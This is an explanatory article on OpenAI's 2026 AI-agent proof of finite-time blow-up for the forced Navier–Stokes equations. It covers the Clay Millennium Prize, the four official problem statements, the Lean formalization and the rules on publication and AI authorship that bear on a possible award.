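# The Clay Millennium Prize and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

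## The Millennium Prize and OpenAI's announcement of September 2026

In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, announced the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics, and offered $1 million for the solution to each. On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a proof that settles one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is the question of whether the standard equations for the motion of a fluid can break down. A large group of AI agents (programs that pursue a task on their own, running code and reading documents) found the proof, and a computer checked every step.

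The result is proved, but as of 6 December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute had made no award for Navier–Stokes and had announced no decision. In its latest statement, the *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, the institute wrote that it was still following how mathematicians come to understand the work, and defended the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation. Its rules, summarized in MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it will consider a solution. OpenAI wrote in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it does not intend to claim the money.

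### The institute and its seven problems

Landon T. Clay, a Boston businessman, and his wife, Lavinia D. Clay, founded the Clay Mathematics Institute in September 1998, according to the institute's *History*. Clay had studied English at Harvard and made his career in finance and venture capital. He had also studied some mathematics as a serviceman in the last months of the Second World War. In its obituary of him, the institute traced its founding to that time and to his conviction that histories of civilization constantly undervalue mathematicians' contributions.

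In early 1998, Clay was planning a foundation for software. Over lunch that April, he asked for the opinion of Arthur Jaffe, a Harvard mathematician whose professorship he had endowed. Jaffe recalls in *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics* that he said a software foundation would have trouble competing with large companies and that mathematics made more sense. By June, Clay had agreed. In October he transferred shares to the new institute as its endowment, and in November Jaffe became its first president.

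A prize for a few outstanding problems was on Jaffe's list of projects from the start. The first plan was to collect fifty problems in a book and later pick out at most twelve. Andrew Wiles, who had proved Fermat's Last Theorem and sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, talked him out of it because an open competition might offend powerful mathematicians who felt that nobody had listened to them. The board's four members (Jaffe, Wiles, Alain Connes and Edward Witten) chose the problems themselves, with advice from trusted colleagues. Each listed important, difficult questions that mathematicians had long tried and failed to solve. Where a question came in several forms, they preferred the simplest. They had not fixed the number of problems beforehand, and by the end of 1999 they had seven. Jaffe acknowledges that another board would have produced a different list.

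The institute announced the problems on 24 May 2000 at the Collège de France in Paris, the city where David Hilbert had presented his 23 problems in 1900. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Prize Problems* explains that the board wanted to record the hardest questions mathematicians were already struggling with, whereas Hilbert had wanted to define new challenges. The board also wanted to show the public that mathematics still had unsolved problems.

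The institute decided the size of the prizes late in its planning. Jaffe had intended a fund that would grow each year, so that an early solution would earn a modest award and a late one much more. Then, in the spring of 2000, the publisher Faber & Faber offered $1 million for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture within two years. Jaffe worried that this offer would draw attention away from the institute's, so he proposed offering $7 million from the outset, $1 million per problem, with no time limit. The directors committed the money from the endowment without putting it in a separate account. Jaffe thought the problems were hard enough that many solutions were unlikely to arrive soon.

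The table summarizes the seven questions and gives the label the institute attached to each on 23 November 2026, according to MathWorld.

| Problem | The question, roughly | Institute's label |
|---|---|---|
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | For certain cubic equations in two variables, does counting solutions in remainder arithmetic reveal how plentiful the solutions in fractions are? | Unsolved |
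| Hodge conjecture | How much of the shape of the solution set of algebraic equations can further algebraic equations describe? | Unsolved |
| Navier–Stokes equation | Does smooth fluid motion in three dimensions always stay smooth? | Active |
| P versus NP | If a solution is easy to check, is it also easy to find? | Unsolved |
| Poincaré conjecture | Is every closed three-dimensional space in which any loop shrinks to a point equivalent to a sphere? | Solved |
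| Riemann hypothesis | Do all the non-obvious zeros of the zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread, lie on one line? | Active |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Do the quantum Yang–Mills equations of particle physics have a rigorous solution, with a lowest mass above zero? | Unsolved |

The institute has awarded one prize, to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for the Poincaré conjecture, and he declined it. The two "active" problems are the ones AI systems helped to settle in the autumn of 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, settled the second, the Riemann hypothesis, in November, working with the company's model Claude.

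### What the equations describe

The Navier–Stokes equations date from the nineteenth century and carry the names of Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes. Engineers and scientists use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study the flow of blood. In compact form they read:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

div u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point and time, and p is the pressure. The first line is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, applied to a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration, which can come both from the flow changing over time at a given spot and from the parcel moving to a spot where the flow is different. The right side gives the forces, which are friction within the fluid (whose strength is the viscosity ν), differences in pressure, and an external force f, such as gravity or the push of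 a propeller. The second line means that the fluid is incompressible, so as much flows into any region as flows out.

Solving the equations means finding u and p for all later times, given the velocity at time zero. Charles Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), the official description of the problem, sets two conditions for a physically reasonable solution in unbounded space. The kinetic energy must stay below some fixed limit, and u and p must be smooth, meaning they can be differentiated any number of times at every point and every moment. A smooth flow has no jumps or kinks, and its speed does not become infinite anywhere.

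Mathematicians have long known that, with no external force, a fluid that starts smoothly stays smooth for at least a short time. If the smooth solution lasts only until some finite time, which Fefferman calls the "blowup time", the velocity grows without bound as that time approaches. This is called blow-up, or the formation of a singularity. Without an external force, it never happens in two dimensions, or in three if the initial velocity is small enough. For three-dimensional flow in general, Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a weaker, averaged sense, but he could not show that they remain smooth, and nobody else could settle the question for some ninety years.

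Bounded energy does not by itself rule out infinite speed. Suppose a ball of spinning fluid shrinks to half its radius while its speed doubles. The energy per unit volume rises fourfold, but the volume falls to an eighth, so the ball's total energy halves. If the ball keeps shrinking this way, and each halving takes half as long as the one before, its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays bounded. This arithmetic leaves open whether a fluid that obeys the equations can move this way, especially since viscosity constantly smooths the motion.

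OpenAI's proof establishes that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force acts on it. A vortex forms that spirals inward and stretches into a long thin thread, and its core shrinks and speeds up until the speed becomes infinite. The energy stays finite throughout. The force has to be smooth because otherwise the problem would be nearly trivial. One could write down almost any flow that blows up, put it into the first equation and calculate the f needed to drive it. That f would usually become infinite too, so the breakdown would simply be imposed by the force. In OpenAI's construction the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow enormous near the end, but they cancel so exactly that the remainder, which f has to supply, is smooth. This proves statements C and D of the four in the official description, any one of which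 counts as an answer.

The equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, whereas real fluids consist of molecules, so the result does not mean that water in a glass could reach infinite speed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* therefore expects no immediate practical consequences. The result is surprising mathematically because it shows that Newton's law applied to an idealized fluid can lead to infinite speed.

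### What Lean does

On 8 September, OpenAI released a paper with the proof in ordinary mathematical prose and a version of the same result in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A proof on paper skips steps that an expert reader can fill in, and errors tend to go unnoticed in those gaps. In Lean, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and a checking program rejects the proof if any step fails. Lean began as a tool for human mathematicians, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) describes how AI systems that can write code have learned to write proofs in it too.

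OpenAI put its Lean files in a public repository. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody needs to take the company's word for the mathematics. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the theorem in the file, but people must still compare that theorem with the question they meant to ask. This is far less work than reading the proof, since they only need to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

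### How OpenAI made the proof

The figures below come from OpenAI's own account unless another source is named. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. It has not released this model, which it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its public model at the time. On Tuesday, 1 September, its researchers heard a rumor that somebody had resolved two of the six open Millennium problems, and they decided to try the new model on all six, along with some other hard questions. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

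The researchers divided the agents into groups. Agents could send messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received the versions of the problem that assert smoothness and others received the versions that assert breakdown, so the system searched for a proof and a disproof at the same time.

OpenAI's agents first solved an easier problem, whether solutions of the Euler equations can blow up. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and the question was famous but not one of the seven Millennium problems. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a blow-up with no external force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at a time. The Pioneer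 reported a single effort that grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000. The scale is about right, but in OpenAI's account the first 100 or so were working on the Euler problem.

The agents reached the proof on Saturday, 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agent was launched. The 88 hours therefore seem to include the work on Euler, which would leave less than two days for the concentrated push on Navier–Stokes. GPT-6 Astra, the public model, then took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

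To reach the Navier–Stokes result, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens (words or fragments of words), a little under half of the roughly 300 billion tokens they used on all the problems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. A radio commentary by Kristjan Port, which appeared in Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), put the cost of computing and electricity at $10 million or more. Both estimates exceed the value of the prize.

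OpenAI's researchers also guided the search. After the groups had worked for a time on different approaches, the researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group, and passed them to the others. The successful group received such guidance. In The Straits Times, the researcher Dan Roberts compared the job to that of a bumblebee carrying pollen. OpenAI also replaced the model with a further-trained version during the search.

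The rumor that had prompted OpenAI's work was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had proved blow-up for the Euler equations with an external force, which is not a Millennium problem, and they announced the result about twelve hours before OpenAI published. A dispute over credit began the same day.

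## Whether the proof answers the question the institute posed

OpenAI's theorem meets every condition of statements C and D in the official problem description. The description asks for a proof of any one of four statements, so the theorem answers the question the institute posed. The proof relies on an external force, which the official wording allows. Some commentators object to this because mathematicians mainly want to know what a fluid does without one.

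### The four official statements

Fefferman writes the equations one velocity component at a time:

∂uᵢ/∂t + Σⱼ uⱼ ∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ = ν∆uᵢ − ∂p/∂xᵢ + fᵢ

Σᵢ ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ = 0

u(x, 0) = u°(x)

Here x is a point in space with coordinates x₁, x₂ and x₃, and t is time, starting from zero. The index i stands for one of the three directions, so the first line is three equations. The sign Σ adds the terms for all three directions. The symbol ∂/∂t is the rate of change over time at a fixed point, and ∂/∂xⱼ is the rate of change in direction j. The Laplacian ∆ adds the second derivatives in the three directions. The velocity u, the pressure p and the viscosity ν mean the same as in the compact form, and the components of the external force are f₁, f₂ and f₃. The third line sets the starting flow u°, which must be incompressible.

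Both u° and f must be smooth. In unbounded space they must also die away at large distances, and the force must die away over time too. For the force, the exact condition is

|∂ₓᵅ ∂ₜᵐ f(x, t)| ≤ C(1 + |x| + t)⁻ᴷ

for every derivative (the labels α and m say which) and every power K, where the constant C may depend on these choices. The condition on u° is the same without the time. These bounds stop anyone from producing a breakdown by bringing in something violent from far away. The solution itself must be smooth for all t ≥ 0 and have bounded energy, which Fefferman measures by the integral of |u|² over all of space.

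Solvers may instead work in a periodic space, where the flow repeats in every unit cube. Such a flow cannot decay at large distances, so Fefferman drops that requirement, along with the separate energy condition. The force must still fade with time. An erratum adds that the pressure must repeat in every cube.

| Statement | Space | External force | What a solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | Zero | Every permitted starting flow has a smooth solution with bounded energy for all time |
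| B | Periodic | Zero | Every permitted starting flow has a smooth periodic solution for all time |
| C | Unbounded | Any permitted smooth force | For some starting flow and some force, no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time |
| D | Periodic | Any permitted smooth force | For some starting flow and some force, no smooth periodic solution exists for all time |

The statements do not form two pairs of opposites, because A and C could both be true. Every unforced flow might stay smooth forever, while some smooth force drives a fluid to infinite speed. Disproving A requires a starting flow that breaks down with no force. C is easier to prove because the solver may also choose a force, so a proof of C does not disprove A. But A and C cannot both be false. If A fails, some starting flow has no smooth solution without a force, and that flow proves C with f set to zero, since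 zero is a smooth force.

Fefferman explains that he offered four statements to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". Solvers may ignore external forces when proving smoothness but may use one to prove breakdown.

### OpenAI's theorem and the conditions of C

For every positive viscosity, the main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* gives a smooth force that drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed at time t = 1 while the energy stays bounded. It also rules out any smooth solution with bounded energy that exists for all time under the same force.

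Statement C concerns a positive viscosity ν. OpenAI proves the result for ν = 1 and then converts it to other values. Multiplying all distances and speeds by √ν turns a solution for viscosity 1 into one for viscosity ν, which still breaks down at t = 1.

**Starting flow.** The fluid is at rest, so u° is zero everywhere. It is smooth and incompressible, and it satisfies the decay bounds trivially.

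**External force.** Most of the paper deals with this condition. OpenAI constructs the flow up to time 1 and calculates the force from it. The difficulty is keeping that force smooth, because the vortex alone would require an infinite force in a ring-shaped zone around its core. OpenAI adds small oscillating pulses in that zone. An exponentially small force starts each pulse, the shear of the vortex makes it grow, and viscosity later damps it. Together, the pulses transport momentum in a way that cancels the infinite part of the force.

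C also requires the force to be defined at all times, including after the breakdown. OpenAI proves that every derivative of the force has a limit as t approaches 1, and that these limits are all zero at the point where the speed becomes infinite. The force therefore has a smooth extension past t = 1 that is zero from t = 2 onward. Since the force is also zero outside a bounded region, it satisfies the decay bounds.

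The energy of the core goes to zero as the breakdown approaches. If τ is the time left before the breakdown, the radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height shrinks like τ^(1/2−h), and the top speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The volume is then of order τ^(3/2−h) and the square of the speed is of order τ^(−1−2h), so their product, the energy of the core, is of order τ^(1/2−3h). OpenAI also shows that the force puts only a finite amount of energy into the whole flow by time 1.

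C concerns all possible solutions, so a single flow that blows up would not prove it if another smooth solution, with the same start and the same force, continued past t = 1. OpenAI proves that any such solution with bounded energy would have to coincide with the constructed flow at every moment before t = 1. Its speed would then grow without limit near one point as t approaches 1, which is impossible for a solution that is smooth at t = 1. The argument cannot rely on any assumption about the pressure far away, because C sets no limit on it there, and it makes none.

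D follows with little extra work. OpenAI shrinks the flow to fit inside a unit cube and puts a copy in every cube. The copies never touch, so they do not affect one another. The pressure repeats along with the velocity, as the erratum requires.

### What the 2018 rules ask of an answer

The Clay Mathematics Institute's 2018 *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* requires a solution to be complete and to settle the problem as the official description defines it (section 5(a)). Section 5(d) excludes a paper that does not address the specific questions in that description, even if it deals with closely related ones. Under section 4(d), the solution must have "satisfactorily answered the questions raised by" the description, in the institute's sole judgment. A resolution of Navier–Stokes "in either direction" goes through the standard evaluation under section 5(b).

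Section 5(d) does not exclude OpenAI's paper, because the paper names statements C and D and cites Fefferman's text for them. The clause would exclude OpenAI's separate result on the Euler equations, which Fefferman notes are not on the prize list. Section 5(b) treats a proof of breakdown the same as a proof of smoothness. A full proof of C meets the completeness requirement in section 5(a), because the official problem is to prove one of the four statements.

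Section 4(d) gives the institute more discretion because the word "satisfactorily" requires a judgment, and section 3(a) lets the institute interpret or even modify its rules. The institute could in principle decide that a forced breakdown is not satisfactory, but it would then be rejecting an answer that its own problem description allows.

A neighboring clause makes that outcome less likely. Section 5(c) covers the five problems other than Navier–Stokes and P versus NP. If a counterexample to one of them exposes only a special case, and the original problem survives rewording, the Clay Mathematics Institute may recommend a small prize from other funds. Navier–Stokes instead falls under section 5(b), which prescribes the standard evaluation, so a critic could not use section 5(c) to treat forced breakdown as a special case and the unforced question as the problem that survives.

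The Clay Mathematics Institute has not ruled on whether the proof answers its question. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) of 11 September says that the problem "has apparently been settled" and does not distinguish between forced and unforced breakdown.

### The objection to the force

The trade press made the objection most bluntly. Park (2026), in *OpenAI’s 10,000-Agent Navier-Stokes Claim Solves the Wrong Problem*, wrote that OpenAI had solved a version that "doesn't qualify for the prize". This is wrong, because C and D expressly allow a smooth force. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, was more careful, reporting that many experts saw the finely tuned force as a loophole in the problem's wording, but did not name any of them. Shaw (2026), in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*, also used the word "loophole".

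Fefferman's own remarks give the objection some support as a view about what is mathematically interesting. Earlier researchers had found singularities in fluids enclosed by walls, and he told Quanta Magazine that the case without walls matters more because a wall may cause the singularity through its contact with the fluid. Without one, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". One could likewise argue that a singularity in a forced fluid may come from the force. His official description of the problem also leans this way when it surveys what was known, since it presents the alternative to A and B as a starting flow that breaks down without any force.

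Even so, Fefferman chose to let solvers use a force, and he told Quanta after the announcement that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". Quanta described the prize version as a question about smooth forces. Scientific American reported on 8 September that a Millennium problem had been solved for the second time. A day before OpenAI published, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that experts now widely expected breakdown with a smooth force to be possible, and that it should even be possible without one. He treated both as goals that nobody had yet reached.

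*A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 27 November 2026) gives a self-contained proof of OpenAI's result and shows that a flow can blow up under a force that never exceeds a given positive bound, however small. Lei and Ren start the clock shortly before the breakdown, when the vortex is already spinning, and magnify the small region where the singularity forms. The force fades so quickly near the singularity that it is still tiny after magnification. But each bound comes with its own starting flow, so letting the force shrink to zero does not produce an unforced breakdown, and the result does not settle A.

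*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) takes a smooth flow, splices in a very small copy of a flow that blows up, and adjusts the force so that the combined flow still satisfies the equations. The starting velocity and earlier history of the original flow stay the same. Under a loose enough measure of the size of forces, the adjusted force can be arbitrarily close to the original. Under measures at or above a critical threshold of strictness, this no longer holds for every force.

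### The unforced question since September

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof of unforced breakdown in both unbounded and periodic space. A complete proof would show that A and B are false. It would also prove C and D a second time, with the force set to zero.

Their method differs from OpenAI's. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, they first compute an approximate solution that is discretely self-similar, repeating the same pattern on ever smaller and faster scales. They then use rigorous estimates to show that an exact solution lies nearby. Lei and Ren class the resulting singularity as Type I, in which the speed grows no faster than the inverse square root of the time left, the natural rate for these equations. OpenAI's singularity is Type II because its vortex speeds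 up slightly faster than that.

The public could not yet check the whole unforced proof when it appeared. Faisal reported on 21 November that the Lean version runs to about 600,000 lines but assumes the existence of a particular numerical profile, the approximate solution the argument starts from. Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released the profile. They had published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that will later show whether the file has changed, and wrote that the profile would follow soon. They had also held back a separate check in interval arithmetic, a way of computing that tracks every rounding error. Lean had therefore confirmed only that if a profile with the right properties exists, an unforced fluid can blow up.

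Tao found the general strategy broadly clear but wrote that the paper needed more work to become "a proper, professionally written proof". Buckmaster himself called it unpolished and heavily LLM-assisted. The unforced question has an announced answer, but one essential piece of it was not public as of 21 November. OpenAI's proof of C does not depend on how the unforced question is resolved.

### The Lean statement and the official wording

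Lean checks only the theorem in the file, so a person has to compare that theorem, including its definitions of words such as "smooth" and "solution", with Fefferman's statement C. Earlier attempts to write the problem in Lean show how easy it is to get the statement wrong.

In March 2025, Kim Morrison examined one public version and described a flaw on the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). Its final statement was that, for a given "problem", either a smooth solution exists or it breaks down, but the "problem" already included the starting conditions. The statement therefore concerned one flow at a time, whereas the official versions concern every permitted flow or the existence of one that breaks down. Tomas Skrivan looked at the same project in January 2026, after someone had used it to support an unrelated claim to have solved Navier–Stokes. In the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026),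 he said he thought the statement was wrong, and pointed out that its solutions had an end time T that was an ordinary real number, and therefore finite. The official versions require solutions that last forever, and mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short time.

Joining the four versions with "or" would also be a mistake. A and C cannot both be false, so anyone could use logic alone to prove that at least one of the four holds, without learning anything about fluids. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of such statements, deliberately keeps the alternatives separate.

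Smaller choices, such as how to define the derivative, also matter. Google DeepMind maintains its own Lean version of Fefferman's four statements, which predates OpenAI's proof. Because the equations must hold from t = 0 onward, DeepMind's version uses a derivative that depends only on times t ≥ 0. Lean's ordinary derivative uses both sides of a point and returns zero when no derivative exists, so a careless definition could change the equation at t = 0 without any warning.

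OpenAI's Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, has separate theorems for C and D, each for every positive viscosity. The accompanying description summarizes both correctly, including the bounded energy in C, but omits the decay bounds on the starting flow and the force, which a reader has to find in the Lean definitions. The repository also has instructions for Comparator, a tool that checks whether a proof establishes a separately written theorem statement. A skeptic could use it with an independent statement of C.

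No outside reader appears to have published a line-by-line comparison of OpenAI's Lean theorem with the official text. The theorem in OpenAI's paper is in ordinary mathematical language, so it is easier to compare, and it matches statement C. Lei and Ren have also proved the forced breakdown in prose. In their proof, the force is smooth and vanishes outside a bounded region, the fluid starts at rest, and its energy stays bounded. If the Lean statement turned out to contain a mistake, these prose proofs would still support the result.

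## Publication in a refereed journal and the two-year wait

OpenAI's proof does not yet appear to meet the first procedural condition for the prize, which is publication in a Qualifying Outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal. OpenAI put the paper on its website and the Lean code on GitHub. As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor any journal appears to have announced a submission or an acceptance. The institute can relax this condition, and its only award so far went to a mathematician who never sent his proof to a journal. But it must also wait two years after publication, so under the current rules it cannot make an award for OpenAI's proof before 8 September 2028.

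### What counts as a Qualifying Outlet

Section 4 of the 2018 rules allows an award "if and only if" a Proposed Solution meets four conditions, the first of which is publication in a Qualifying Outlet. Section 6 of the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules defines this as a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute that has all of the following:

- an editorial board with named members whom outsiders can contact;
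- an editor or board member who knows the world's mathematicians well enough to find a suitable referee;
- a published refereeing process that, in the institute's opinion, ensures that experts in the problem's field review and verify each paper;
- a place on the list of publications in MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database of research literature.

A publication must meet all of these requirements to qualify. Refereeing is the most demanding, because experts have to verify the paper. A journal whose referees judged only a result's importance would not satisfy this requirement.

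Authors cannot find out in advance whether a journal qualifies, because the Clay Mathematics Institute keeps no list of qualifying journals, does not certify individual ones and does not advise authors where to submit. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, a web page that introduces the 2018 document, states that the institute will offer no further guidance. In practice, a leading journal such as the Annals of Mathematics would almost certainly qualify. The journal's *Editorial Board* page lists among its editors Sergiu Klainerman of Princeton University, an expert on partial differential equations, the branch of mathematics that includes Navier–Stokes.

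Section 6(f) allows an exception for solutions that appear elsewhere. The institute may relax or remove any of the four listed requirements if experts in the field, whom it chooses, advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. Under section 6(a)(ii), the scientific advisory board must also recommend the relaxed conditions, and the board of directors must approve them.

"Likely to be correct" is a modest standard, and experts could advise that a solution meets it long before mathematicians in general accept the solution. But the exception only affects where a solution may appear. The two-year wait, general acceptance and the institute's examination are still required.

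The Clay Mathematics Institute could use the exception without telling anyone, because section 3(d) keeps its deliberations on the prizes confidential. Nobody may release the records for fifty years unless both boards agree. The institute did not mention the exception in its September 2026 statement on Navier–Stokes or in its update of 4 December, but it may still have asked experts for advice.

Solvers cannot start the process themselves, because the institute accepts no direct submissions or requests to recognize a solution's status. It also will not consider supplementary material from the author. The institute monitors the field itself and assumes in its rules that a plausible solution would be "effectively unmissable".

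### How OpenAI's release compares

OpenAI's website is a company outlet with no independent editors who send papers to outside referees, and GitHub hosts whatever its users upload. Neither comes close to meeting the standard definition, so the September release can count only under the exception.

Section 6(e) calls for review by "appropriate experts", so the Lean check does not replace refereeing. It does help with the exception, because experts who had compared the Lean theorem with the official problem would have strong reason to advise that the solution was likely to be correct. The institute could still refuse to relax its conditions, because section 6(f) leaves the decision to its "sole and unfettered discretion".

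If OpenAI publishes in a journal, the status of the Lean code will depend on what the journal prints. If the journal prints only the prose paper, the code on GitHub might count as supplementary material, which the institute would not consider if OpenAI sent it in. But the files are public, and the rules don't prohibit the institute's experts from running them on their own initiative.

Alternatively, other mathematicians could publish the proof. The rules require the Proposed Solution to be published, but they do not specify who must write the published version. Lei and Ren (2026) give a two-part account of OpenAI's argument in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. They describe their account as readable and accessible, and claim no original contribution.

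If a refereed journal accepted that account, the institute might treat it as the qualifying publication of OpenAI's solution. The simplified proof by Lei and Ren might interest a journal more because it contains new arguments and stronger results. If a journal accepted it, the institute would have to decide whether it was OpenAI's Proposed Solution in another form or a separate one with its own two-year wait. The rules do not settle either point. As of November 2026, both works were preprints, which are papers circulated before peer review.

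### What journals say about AI authors

OpenAI could not submit its paper to the Annals of Mathematics in its present form. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), OpenAI is the paper's author, although the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* require human authors and specifically exclude AI agents. Authors must take full responsibility for the content, including its correctness and the accuracy of its citations.

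The policy does not ban proofs found by an AI system. Every manuscript must include a declaration of AI use, and if a tool contributed an idea or a proof, the authors should describe that contribution and say where in the paper it appears. OpenAI's declaration would have to cover the paper's central argument. OpenAI would need at least one person willing to sign the paper and answer for it, but no signer would have to pretend to have found the proof.

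Signing might be a serious commitment. According to Port's commentary in Daily Baltic, several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. The Lean check would give them good grounds to vouch for the theorem, but it would not help with the citations or with a referee's questions about why a step in the prose works.

The Annals of Mathematics also has an older policy of considering computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems. Under it, referees check the human part of the proof, which reduces the original problem to one that a computer can handle. The policy describes proofs in which people supply the reasoning and a machine does a large calculation. It does not fit OpenAI's paper well, because AI supplied the reasoning and the full argument is written in ordinary mathematical prose, which referees could read.

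Other publishers have similar rules on authorship, but they differ on whether AI may write the paper. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an extract from the ethical policy for its journals, says that generative AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot be accountable for the work, but it allows authors to use them responsibly. *AI-Policy for Authors*, from De Gruyter Brill, which publishes Crelle's Journal, one of the oldest mathematics journals, refuses papers that AI tools generated, mainly because such tools cannot take responsibility. Under a strict reading of this policy, adding human names to OpenAI's paper would not be enough, and people would have to write a new version.

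Rules on disclosing AI use are still developing. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) urged journals and conferences to require detailed statements of how authors had used AI. According to the introduction to the essay's series on the future of publishing, AI has made papers easy to produce, but refereeing them still takes a lot of work. This could affect how long a journal takes to review a proof like OpenAI's, and time under review does not count toward the prize's two-year wait.

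### What arXiv says

Mathematicians usually post a paper on arXiv, a public preprint server, before or while they submit it to a journal. In 2023, arXiv decided that programs such as ChatGPT could not be authors. infoDOCKET's *AI* (2023), which reproduced part of the announcement, gives two of arXiv's reasons: a program cannot take responsibility for a paper or agree to the server's terms and conditions.

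People may still use AI. *Policies on Generative AI for Scholarly Writing* quotes the arXiv rule that authors must report any significant use of text-generating tools. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however they produced it.

That wording concerns individuals and does not directly address a paper signed by a company. One precedent for such a paper is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which first appeared on arXiv in March 2023 under the company's name alone.

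In 2026, arXiv became stricter about careless use of language models. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked output risk a year's suspension. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as citations to papers that do not exist or instructions that the model left in the text. The Aperiodical noted that after the suspension, arXiv will take an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. A computer-checked theorem would not be unchecked output, but invented references in the accompanying prose could still lead to a suspension.

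arXiv also introduced a new limit on how often people may submit, which Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called a stopgap while arXiv works out best practice for advanced AI tools. Submissions had reached 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The limit would not prevent OpenAI from posting a single paper.

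Posting the proof on arXiv would bring it closer to normal mathematical practice, but it would not satisfy the standard definition of a Qualifying Outlet. arXiv has moderators who screen submissions, but no referees to verify proofs. The institute would still need to use the exception.

### Proofs that nobody yet understands

Some mathematicians think journals are the wrong place for certain AI results. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, a set of recommendations dated 29 September 2026, drew on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. The survey was about a different case, OpenAI's announcement that it had many results whose details it had not released. The recommendations, however, apply to any AI company with important mathematical results.

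Their recommendations depend on whether a person understands the paper. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, that person should post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands it yet, the company should put it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. The repository should give each paper a permanent identifier and record later changes. The company should also search the literature for earlier ideas, publish its prompts, estimate the computing cost and, as far as possible, have a computer check the proof.

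This second route could keep an AI-generated solution out of a Qualifying Outlet for a long time. A repository without referees doesn't meet the standard definition, so a company that followed the recommendations would depend on the institute's exception until some mathematician understood the proof well enough to submit it. That may not take long for Navier–Stokes, because Lei and Ren have already written an exposition and a simplification.

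Mathematicians are also improving AI-written papers without a journal. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) described a public GitHub project where specialists annotate and revise the mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October, clarifying proofs and adding missing citations. Tao announced the project that same month. Torres noted that the papers had no formal peer review process. A similar project for the Navier–Stokes proof could improve the text and might help persuade experts, but it would not by itself count as refereeing under section 6(e).

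### The two-year wait and what follows it

Section 4(b) of the 2018 rules requires at least two years to pass after publication in a Qualifying Outlet. Section 7(a) requires the solution to survive "rigorous examination by the global mathematics community" for at least two years, and repeats that the condition in section 4(b) must be met before the institute may begin its own examination.

These periods are most naturally read as running at the same time, for a total of two years. Under Section 7(a), the mathematicians' examination takes place "after publication in a Qualifying Outlet", so both periods can start on the same day. If they ran one after the other, the institute's examination could not begin for four years, but the rules require only two years since publication before it begins. The summary on the Clay Mathematics Institute's website also lists a single two-year condition.

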